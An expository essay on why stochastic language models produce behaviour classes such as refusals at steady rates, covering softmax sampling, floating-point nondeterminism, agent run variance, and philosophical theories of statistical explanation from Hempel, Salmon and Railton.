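# Explaining classes of behaviour in stochastic AI systems without predicting individual outputs

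## How a model turns a prompt into an output, and what a class of behaviour is

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Most of these systems involve chance. Someone who sends a chatbot the same prompt twice will often get two different answers, and nobody can predict the exact wording. Over many runs, though, particular kinds of answer appear at fairly steady rates. For example, a model might refuse a borderline request one time in three, or make up a source one time in twenty. Explaining a class of behaviour means accounting for such a rate without predicting individual answers. Following a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as it writes a single word helps show where the rate comes from.

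### One step of text generation

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It writes one token at a time, in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this loop to explain why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

The loop starts from the context, which consists of the prompt, any operator instructions placed before it, and whatever the model has written so far. The network converts the context into a long list of numbers. It also stores a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, fixed since training. To score a token, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means the token fits well after this context. The scores are not yet probabilities, because they can be negative and need not add up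 to 1.

A formula with the name softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature, token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T first doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the top token's probability rises to about 0.87.

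| Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how far the most likely token is ahead of the others, but not the tokens' ranking. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs skip it and pick the token with the highest score.

At any other temperature, a random draw picks the next token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) pictures a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. A dart thrown at random lands on one piece, and that piece's token comes next. With the scores above and a temperature of 1, the dart hits the first token's piece two times in three. In a computer, the dart is a number from a pseudo-random generator, whose starting value, the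 seed, determines every throw. Aboulalaâ stresses that the dart carries no information about language, and that the network's computation is finished once the lengths are set. So, apart from small numerical noise, anything that makes refusals more common after one prompt than after another must act through the token probabilities.

Many systems also limit which tokens can be chosen. They keep only the k most likely tokens, or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 95%, and then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of a given answer therefore depends on both the model and its settings. Users now have less control over those settings. Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models now reject any values other than their preset ones, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns in its documentation that Claude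 Sonnet 5 silently ignores a temperature set by the user.

The model adds the sampled token to the end of the context, then computes new scores for the next token. It stops when it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Each token changes the context for all later ones, so an early token can greatly affect the rest of the output. Hydari and Iqbal give the made-up example of a customer-support system whose next token determines how it handles a refund. At temperature 1, it looks up the order with probability 0.64, passes the case to a human with probability 0.20, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.14 and denies the request with probability 0.02. About one in five customers who send the same message would therefore reach a human, because of the random draw rather than anything in the message.

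### Too many outputs to list

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Drawing one token at a time is therefore equivalent to drawing a whole text from all possible texts with those product probabilities. The output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities that a model and its sampling settings give to every possible output. Sampling means drawing one output from that distribution.

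Nobody can write the distribution down in full because there are too many possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, texts of twenty tokens. For a hundred tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, Aboulalaâ puts the number at around 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish with almost no probability, but there are still far too many sensible ones to go through.

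Choosing the most likely token at each step also does little to predict the output. Suppose that token always has a probability of 0.45. After only seven tokens, the sequence of most likely tokens has a probability of 0.45⁷, or about 0.0037, so the model would write it in fewer than one run in 250. At a hundred tokens, the model would in practice never write the sequence, even though no other sequence of that length is more likely.

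Much of the variation between outputs has no practical effect. Two refusals may share few words and still leave the user in the same position. Hydari and Iqbal therefore distinguish differences in wording from differences in action. A support system that phrases an apology in two ways is still taking the same action, but it takes different actions if it refunds one customer and refuses the next.

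### The probability of a class

A class of behaviour is a set of outputs that share a stated property, whatever their wording. All the outputs that refuse the request form one class, and all those that contain a made-up reference form another. The class probability is the total probability of the members:

P(class) = sum of P(output) over every output in the class

Plain addition is enough because a run yields one output only, so no two members can occur together.

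In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied how much of their training text models can reproduce. They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probabilities of three continuations. The exact original had a probability of 0.1431, a slightly altered version 0.1477, and another near copy 0.0671. The model therefore produces the exact words in about one run in seven, but it produces a member of the class "the passage, give or take a few words" in at least 0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579 of runs, more than one in three.

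The figure is "at least" because the class contains more than these three continuations. If it includes every 50-token text that differs from the original in at most two places, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Cooper and colleagues count over 10¹² members. Researchers therefore usually estimate the class's probability by running the prompt many times and measuring the share of outputs that fall in the class. This share is the class's frequency, and the error in the estimate shrinks as the number of runs grows.

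Strictly speaking, even one text is a small class, because different sequences of tokens can produce it. A model could write "refund" as a single token or as "re" followed by "fund". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that the probability of a string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

A smaller invented example shows how a class probability hangs together. Suppose a model's answer to some prompt begins with either "Sure" (probability 0.7) or "No" (0.3). After "Sure" a refusal follows with probability 0.1, when the model starts out willing and then backs off. After "No" it follows with probability 0.9; the exceptions are answers like "No problem, here you go". A refusal can come about by either route, so its probability is

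0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

A thousand runs will give about 340 refusals. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15, so about 95% of batches of a thousand runs will contain between 310 and 370 refusals. This forecast is quite precise, and it required no knowledge of what any refusal would look like. The 0.1 and the 0.9 are themselves totals over huge numbers of continuations that nobody went through.

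The sum also shows how the refusal rate depends on each probability in it. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of "No" from 0.3 to 0.5, the refusal rate rises from 0.34 to 0.50. If the model instead refuses twice as often after "Sure", the rate rises only to 0.41.

### Who decides what belongs

Adding up the probabilities of the outputs in a class requires a rule for which outputs belong to it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) defines a behaviour as a characteristic of the output that a downstream classifier detects. This classifier, commonly called a judge, may be a program or a person. A class probability is always the probability that a particular judge will detect the behaviour in an output.

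Refusal looks like an easy thing to recognise, and often it is. But Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models apply the same written rubric to the same 35,005 answers, sorting them into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found 30,453 refusals, or 87%. The other, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found 28,136, or 80%. The largest block of disagreement was 1,580 answers that Llama took for refusals and Claude for partial answers. How to count partial answers can matter even more for a single prompt. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage, the model refused in 10 runs of 20, answered partially in 7 and complied in 3. Its refusal rate is 50%, or 85% if a partial answer counts as a refusal. (The 20 runs span four temperatures, so either figure is an average over several output distributions.)

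A judge can also label the same output differently from one time to the next. Larsen looked at 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five answers identical to the last character, and in 9 cases the Claude judge did not give all five the same label. With a judge like that, an output belongs to the class only with some probability, so the sum has to weight each output by the probability that the judge puts it in the class.

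Researchers deal with this by writing the definition down and checking the judge against people. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of the reasons models give when they refuse, adapted a codebook for human annotators into instructions for GPT-5.5 and compared its labels with human ones on 100 examples before using it to label all 3,200 answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a purpose-trained classifier matched the human label on 96.3% of answers, and a search for stock phrases matched it on 90.0%. Those figures exclude the roughly 11% of answers on which the annotators disagreed, so they probably overstate the accuracy of both methods a little. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 95% of answers. Some vagueness at the edge of the class seems unavoidable. A comparison between two prompts or two models has to use the same judge for both, or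 a difference between judges can be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

### Four questions in one

The question "Why did the model refuse?" can mean at least four things, and people switch between them without noticing. Each meaning has a separate answer in the "Sure" or "No" example.

- *Why did this output occur?* The question concerns one run and its exact words. An answer, a single-output explanation, would have to go through every draw that led to those words.
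- *Why did an output of this class occur?* This is still about one run, but only about its being a refusal. Perhaps the run opened with "No", after which nine answers in ten are refusals.
- *Why does the class have the probability it has?* No particular run comes into it. Refusal has a probability of 0.34 because of the four numbers in the sum, and one can go on to ask what in the network or its training produced those numbers.
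- *Why does the probability differ between two conditions?* A reworded prompt made "No" likelier, and refusals rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

An answer to either of the last two is a class-level explanation.

Goethals and colleagues show why the fourth question needs its own form. People often explain an ordinary program's decision by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if it had been smaller. Goethals and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an early language model, with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". In 100 runs, the stories were mostly gloomy, but some were cheerful. In another 100 runs without the word "horrible", the stories were more cheerful on average, but many were still gloomy. The word therefore explains a shift in the distribution of stories. We can't say that a particular gloomy story would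 have been cheerful without it, and running the unchanged prompt again might also have produced a cheerful one.

Epidemiologists have made the same distinction for decades. They study rates of disease even though, as Ahlbom (2020) notes in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, they can't predict with certainty whether a given person will fall ill. *Historical perspective* describes how the epidemiologist Syme taught students to separate two questions: why one group has more disease than another, and why one member of a group gets sick while another stays well. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a 1984 lecture, Rose warned that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause, comparing the sick with the healthy inside that population will fail to find it. The comparison shows only what makes some people more susceptible.

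Repeated runs of a single prompt are a population of this kind, since every run has the same prompt, model and settings. Comparing the 340 refusals with the other 660 answers would show that most refusals open with "No", but it could not show that a certain word in the prompt had raised the probability of "No" to 0.3, because all thousand runs include that word. Finding that out requires changing the word and running the prompt again.

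## Where the randomness comes from and how far it can be removed

A model given the same prompt a thousand times, with the same settings, produces different texts. For a chatbot, this variation has two possible sources: the random draws that pick the tokens, and tiny differences in the arithmetic behind the token probabilities. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop so that it can search, run code or send messages. Agents have a third source of variation, because the files, web pages and databases they work with can change between runs.

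### Pseudo-random draws

Engineers add the random draws on purpose, and these draws are the easiest source of randomness to remove. They come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that starts from a seed, repeatedly applies a fixed formula, and outputs numbers with no visible pattern.

Throwing a dart at a line is one way to use these numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe another, which most modern serving programs use because it is faster on graphics chips. The program gives each token i its own random number gᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

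next token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. For example, with the scores 2, 1 and 0 again and a temperature of 1, the seed might produce the random numbers −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the second token is chosen even though the first was more likely, and anyone who knew the seed could have calculated this beforehand.

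Hydari and Iqbal explain why two copies of a model produce the same text if they have the same weights, context, decoding settings and random number generator state, and their arithmetic agrees exactly. Both copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same token and add it to their contexts, so the contexts remain identical at every step.

Making the arithmetic agree exactly is the hard part. Karvonen and colleagues gave a checking program the seed and the text from another installation, and had it compute which token it would have picked at each position. Over 98% of the picks matched, but the checker always had the original text up to that point, whereas a copy writing on its own would diverge from the original at the first mismatch. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, the copy would get through 100 tokens without a mismatch only about 13% of the time.

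### Why temperature zero still varies

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where there are no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

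Rounding causes this. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because every addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals. A token's score comes from a long series of such sums, so it also depends slightly on the order of the additions.

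Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition changes between identical requests mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines, called kernels, split long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. With only a few requests, a kernel may divide one sum among several processors that would otherwise sit idle, then add up the parts. A user's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab found that the common explanation, that a graphics chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave results that were identical to the last bit. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same batch always gives the same results, but no user can see or repeat the other people's requests.

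The remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Rounding changes the output at temperature zero only where two tokens nearly tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*: "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's answers diverged on over 90% of a set of maths problems with the common 16-bit number format BF16, and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. On a contest of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, or about three problems. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer varied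 most.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7, with 64 runs per problem, and the standard deviation across setups was below 0.9 points for every model. A tiny difference in scores shifts the probabilities only slightly under sampling, but at temperature zero it can change the answer if the top scores are nearly tied.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured those shifts directly. They ran prompts 50 times alongside other requests, using four models and four kinds of chip, and recorded token probabilities instead of text. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was sizeable only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula: at temperature 1, a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1,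 a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, and a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. (The two studies disagree about batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues in smaller ones, perhaps because one varied the neighbouring prompts and the other the number of chips.)

Fu and colleagues conclude that this noise can substantially affect sampled text. This is true of individual texts, but a class probability is much less sensitive. In the invented example where an answer begins with "Sure" or "No", suppose the probability of "No" varies between 0.28 and 0.32 with the server's load. The refusal rate then varies between 0.324 and 0.356. Even without this noise, a thousand runs would not give a more precise estimate of the rate.

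A fault that consistently biases the output in one direction is more serious. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that prevented the most likely tokens from being picked. For weeks, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Studying the prompt or the network would not have explained this class of behaviour, because the cause was in the serving software.

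### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a test with 1,000 short answers, Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds and an improved one 42, against 26 for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program. It slows the program by 34.35% on average and by 25% to 45% in most cases, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging. Raising precision to 32 bits doubles both memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, needs 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

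Deterministic output for one user can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forces the whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts the batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids these kernels by padding batches so that the ordinary ones always work on the same shapes, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant methods. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache must also behave repeatably, because they determine what reaches the kernels.

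Even then, the guarantee holds only for fixed hardware and software, and customers of a hosted model control neither. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". *Belief-State Engine* (2026) also lists unannounced model updates and replaced kernels as causes of variation, so it ran any two methods it was comparing on the same day.

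### Agents

An agent has further sources of variation that no seed controls. Those listed by Hydari and Iqbal include the program that assembles the context, which may retrieve different documents, timeouts that trigger retries, and database rows or web pages that may have changed since the last run. Researchers can control some of this variation by recording the tools' outputs and replaying them, or by building an artificial environment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave its agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining variation had to come from the model.

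*ContractBench* (2026) went further by using a simulated clock, seeded randomness, temperature zero and fixed model versions. Repeated runs still gave different results, but mostly on 8 of its 33 tasks. Many of these tasks had tight time or rate limits, so a small difference in when the agent acts can change the result.

The largest measurement comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They had agents work through 500 real software problems ten times for each combination of three models, two control programs and two temperature settings, 60,000 runs in total. Even at temperature zero, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across the ten passes. For one agent, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero only delayed the point at which two runs typically first differed, from token 5 to token 56.

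In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model reasoned identically for 93 tokens about a change to Django, a framework for building websites. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

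This story traces how each run reached its result, but two runs can't show that "search" leads to failure more often than "check" does. Another run that began with "search" might have succeeded. Comparing the two would take many runs from each branch. Developers have the same difficulty after a real failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that they may be unable to tell whether the failure came from a defect, an unlucky draw or something in the environment.

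### Open relative to what is held fixed

Whether an output is determined in advance depends on how much one holds fixed.

| Held fixed | What can still differ between runs |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Model version, settings, draws, arithmetic |
| The prompt, model and settings | Draws, arithmetic |
| All of these and the seed | Arithmetic |
| All of these and the arithmetic | For a single text, nothing; for an agent, its tools and surroundings |

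Class probabilities belong to the second row. In the last row, a given text either occurs or doesn't. (Whether probabilities that vanish in this way are real is a question for the philosophy of science, and comes up later.)

### Replaying a run and explaining it

An output can still be hard to explain even when the run is exactly repeatable. Suppose a model refuses a request with seed 41, and refuses again every time someone replays the run. The replay shows that the weights, prompt, settings and seed together produce this refusal. It doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether the model would also have refused with seed 42. Similarly, Thinking Machines Lab's fix made all the answers about Feynman identical, but it didn't explain why "Queens" and "New York City" had scored almost the same.

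Replay is still useful for finding causes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for testing software updates, because if everything else is fixed and the output changes, the update caused the change. Replaying the same noise under a different prompt can also help to explain a single output, as a later section describes. But a change that alters one output may not alter how often a behaviour occurs. Almost any edit to a prompt can change the result of one close draw, and with it the rest of the text, without changing the refusal rate over a thousand seeds.

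Greedy decoding (generation at temperature zero) has a different problem, because it follows only one path. In the "Sure" or "No" example, it always begins with "Sure", since that token has a probability of 0.7. Refusals are rare after "Sure", so the greedy answer probably complies, and a tester would then see no refusals where sampling gives 34%. If a rewording raises the probability of "No" from 0.3 to 0.49, the refusal rate under sampling rises to 49%, but the greedy answer stays the same and the tester misses the increase. A further rise to 0.51 makes "No" the more likely token, and the greedy answer probably becomes a refusal every time.

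Setting the temperature to zero can change a score substantially. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, so the size of the change depends on the model and the temperatures compared. *GYROval* also cites a warning from Miller, who gives the example of a true-or-false test in which moving to temperature zero shifts the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

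### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic output should not be the normal goal. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

- *Bitwise determinism*: every run gives exactly the same text.
- *Distributional reproducibility*: individual texts differ, but each kind of outcome keeps its frequency.
- *Semantic stability*: the meaning or the result of the task stays the same.

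They would keep bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training, and aim for the other two elsewhere. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a similar view of business software, where runs need to agree only in the properties that matter to the process. Distributional reproducibility is the most useful kind for class-level explanation, because a class probability is a property of the output distribution.

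Their point about safety seems right to me­thodical testers and needs only arithmetic.

If a model gives dangerous instructions in one sampled run in 1,000, its greedy answer will very probably be harmless, and repeating the greedy run will almost never reveal the problem. A thousand sampled runs have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

Their experiments are less convincing. In one, they compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers. On reworded and altered questions, Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But this compares ten answers with one, so it can't separate the effect of sampling from that of voting. In another, they counted a problem as solvable if any one of up to 32 sampled attempts reached the right answer, and blamed greedy decoding when it missed the answer. But one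 of their three problem sets consists of yes-or-no questions, and guessing at random 16 times per question would produce at least one right answer for 99.998% of them.

The argument also rests on tests that wrongly treat "deterministic" and "greedy" as the same thing. SGLang's deterministic mode, as LMSYS describes it, accepts a seed with each request and repeats the output exactly even above temperature zero. A researcher can run a prompt with seeds 1 to 1,000, count the refusals, and later reproduce any one of them. The harm that Joshi and colleagues describe comes from looking at only one output per prompt, which repeatable runs don't require.

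## Whether an outcome left to chance can be explained

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt in 5% of runs, and a user has just received one. The user might ask why the rate is 5%, or why this reply was harmful. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether the second kind of question has an answer. Their examples come mostly from medicine and atomic physics, but their arguments also apply to AI models.

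They disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguishes three aims: to show that an event had to happen, to show that people could have expected it, and to show how it fits into the regularities of the world. In a deterministic world, one account can achieve all three, since the laws that make an eclipse inevitable also let astronomers predict it. But a chance event did not have to happen, and if it was improbable, nobody had reason to expect it. Anyone who explains chance events statistically, by citing probabilities and what changes them, therefore has to either give up some of these aims or leave improbable events unexplained.

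Suppose that, in the 5% case, one reply in ten opens with "Sure", and that 41% of these replies are harmful, compared with 1% of the others. The overall rate of harmful replies is then 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.041 + 0.009 = 0.05.

### Hempel's demand for high probability

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished a deductive and an inductive mode of explanation. A deductive explanation derives the event from a general law and the facts of the case. For example, a crystal turned a flame yellow because it was a sodium salt, and all sodium salts do that. An inductive explanation uses a statistical law instead. John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost everyone who takes it recovers quickly. The form is:

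1. The probability that an F is a G is r, where r is close to 1.
2. This case is an F.
3. So this case is very probably a G.

Here the premises give good grounds for expecting the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Hempel thought any acceptable answer to "Why did X occur?" has to provide such grounds.

By this standard, one can explain a harmless reply to the prompt, because 95% of replies are harmless. One can't explain the harmful reply, because even knowing that it opened with "Sure" only raises the probability that it would be harmful to 41%, which is still too low.

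Hempel's approach works better for the rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he also recognised explanations that deduce a narrow statistical regularity from broader ones. The sum above is a simple example, since the 5% follows from its four numbers. His inductive model also covers the rough result of many runs. In 1,000 runs, the probability of getting between 36 and 64 harmful replies is about 96%.

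One difficulty is that a high probability may have nothing to do with the facts cited. Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* gives the example of a man who gets over a cold within a week after taking vitamin C. The case fits Hempel's form because almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but almost all colds clear up that quickly without it too. Similarly, if 95% of replies are harmless whether the request is polite or rude, the user's "please" does not explain why a reply was harmless.

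The reference-class problem is harder. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the probability of the outcome can differ between them. Sutton (2005), in *Models of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates this with made-up figures for malaria. Suppose that 90% of people infected with the parasite fall ill, but only 5% of infected people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene do. If John is infected and carries one copy of the gene, the first statistic gives strong grounds for expecting him to fall ill and the second for expecting him to stay well, even though both are true.

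Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity, which is roughly that we put the case in the narrowest class that, as far as we know, makes a difference to the probability. For John, this is the class of infected carriers. But whether something is an explanation then depends on what people know. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objects that a new medical discovery could make an explained illness inexplicable, although nothing about the patient had changed.

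With language models, one can narrow the class almost at will. The harmful reply belongs to the replies to this prompt (5% harmful), to those that open with "Sure" (41%), and to those that share its first three sentences (perhaps 99%). At 99%, Hempel would have to accept the harm as explained. But the explanation would consist of the first half of the harmful reply. The user would learn from it when harm had become nearly certain, but not why the run reached that point.

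### Improbable outcomes

The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the best-known counterexample to Hempel's demand. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, sets their probability of developing it at 25% for the sake of the example. If a patient, Jones, has paresis, his syphilis seems to explain it, even though a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that he wouldn't get paresis.

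Salmon gives a parallel example from physics to answer the objection that the explanation satisfies us only because we assume doctors will one day find out what sets the unlucky 25% apart. In an alloy of uranium and lead, one atom decays during a certain minute. Knowing that it was a uranium atom helps explain the decay, because the lead in the alloy is stable. The probability that a given uranium atom decays in a given minute is still tiny, and according to current physics, no further fact distinguishes the atoms that decay from those that don't.

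Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, drew a more general conclusion. He thought that we understand the chance process itself, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Railton supports this with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. He also couldn't explain why it stopped at any particular red stop, since each has a probability of only 1%, even though the wheel can't stop on red without stopping at one of them.

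The exact wording of a model's harmless reply may have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but nobody finds the reply mysterious for that reason. A low probability alone therefore doesn't make an outcome inexplicable.

Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain, and accepted Hempel's kind of explanation for them. Railton objects that this is inconsistent. He argues that ignoring tiny chances makes sense when people are deciding what to do, but an account of how a process works should include them.

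On Jeffrey's view, we can explain a harmful reply by saying that the model draws its replies at random, that 5% of them are harmful, and that this one came up by chance. The same explanation would apply to a harmless reply. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify what in the process affects how often harm occurs, which is what the user or the developer would most like to know.

### Salmon's test for relevance

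Salmon's model supplies the missing part. He writes the question as "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?", where A is the class that the questioner starts from. A factor C belongs in the answer only if it changes the probability of B within that class:

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

Let A be the runs of the prompt and B the harmful replies. If C is opening with "Sure", P(B | A and C) is 0.41 and P(B | A) is 0.05, so the opening is relevant. If C is running the prompt on a Tuesday, both probabilities are 0.05, so the day is irrelevant and is left out of the explanation. Vitamin C is left out of the explanation of the cold for the same reason.

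The next step is to divide A by its relevant factors until no further division changes the probability of B in any part. Salmon calls the result a homogeneous partition. A division may not rely on the outcome, so "runs that contain dangerous instructions" is not allowed. The explanation consists of the probability of B in each part and a statement of which part the case belongs to. If the opening were the only relevant factor, the explanation of the harmful reply would be that 41% of replies that open with "Sure" and 1% of the others are harmful, and that this one opened with "Sure".

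Salmon doesn't require an explanation to make the outcome probable, or even more probable than before. He imagines a game with two biased pennies, used equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose a toss lands heads and the player used the penny biased towards tails. That fact lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. Salmon still counts it as an explanation, because he thinks explaining a result means assembling the relevant factors, even if they give no one reason to expect it. By the same reasoning, we can explain a harmful reply that did not open with "Sure" by stating that it didn't and that its probability was 1%.

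This is hard to accept, and as Woodward points out, it also means that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. Suppose Smith also has untreated syphilis but never develops paresis. We would say that syphilis explains Jones's paresis, but not that it explains why Smith didn't develop it, even though not developing it was the more likely outcome.

Another problem is that a relevant factor may be only a symptom. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing one. Once we know that the atmospheric pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading no longer changes that probability, so Salmon discards the reading. He says that the pressure drop "screens off" the barometer. Similarly, if a safety monitor sounds an alarm whenever a reply opens with "Sure", the alarms will correlate with harm. But among replies that open with "Sure", the alarm doesn't change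 the probability of harm, so we can leave it out of the explanation.

Probabilities alone can't always separate causes from symptoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arrangements that produce the same pattern of statistical relevance: a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, and a common cause B that produces both A and C. Salmon later gave up trying to define causes in purely statistical terms. To find out whether the word "Sure" causes harmful replies or merely accompanies them, a researcher would have to force the model to begin its replies with that word and count the harmful ones again.

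The choice of starting class, A, also limits which factors can appear in the answer. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "I'm a nurse", and deleting it would lower the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 1%. If every run in A contains the sentence, Rose's warning about shared exposures applies, and the sentence can't pass Salmon's test. If half the runs lack it, the overall rate is 3%, and the test compares 5% with 3%. Someone who asks why a reply was harmful usually doesn't say which class they mean.

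### Railton's derivation from a mechanism

Salmon's explanation takes the probabilities as given, whereas Railton wants to know where they come from. His main example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle, a small fragment of the nucleus, during a short interval. He explains the event in four steps:

1. Derive a law from the theory of the mechanism. Classical physics would not let an alpha particle with an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts cross the barrier of about 24 million that surrounds the nucleus. Quantum theory gives it a small probability of getting through. It follows that every such nucleus, if no outside radiation disturbs it, has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of emitting a particle in any interval of length t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238.
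2. State that this was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus.
3. Deduce the probability that this nucleus had of decaying.
4. Add, in parentheses, that it did decay.

The argument proves only that the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying, not that it decayed. Railton thinks the explanation is still complete, because it shows how an improbable decay was possible and notes that it happened. In his view, to ask for a further reason why the nucleus decayed would be to ask for "chances without chance".

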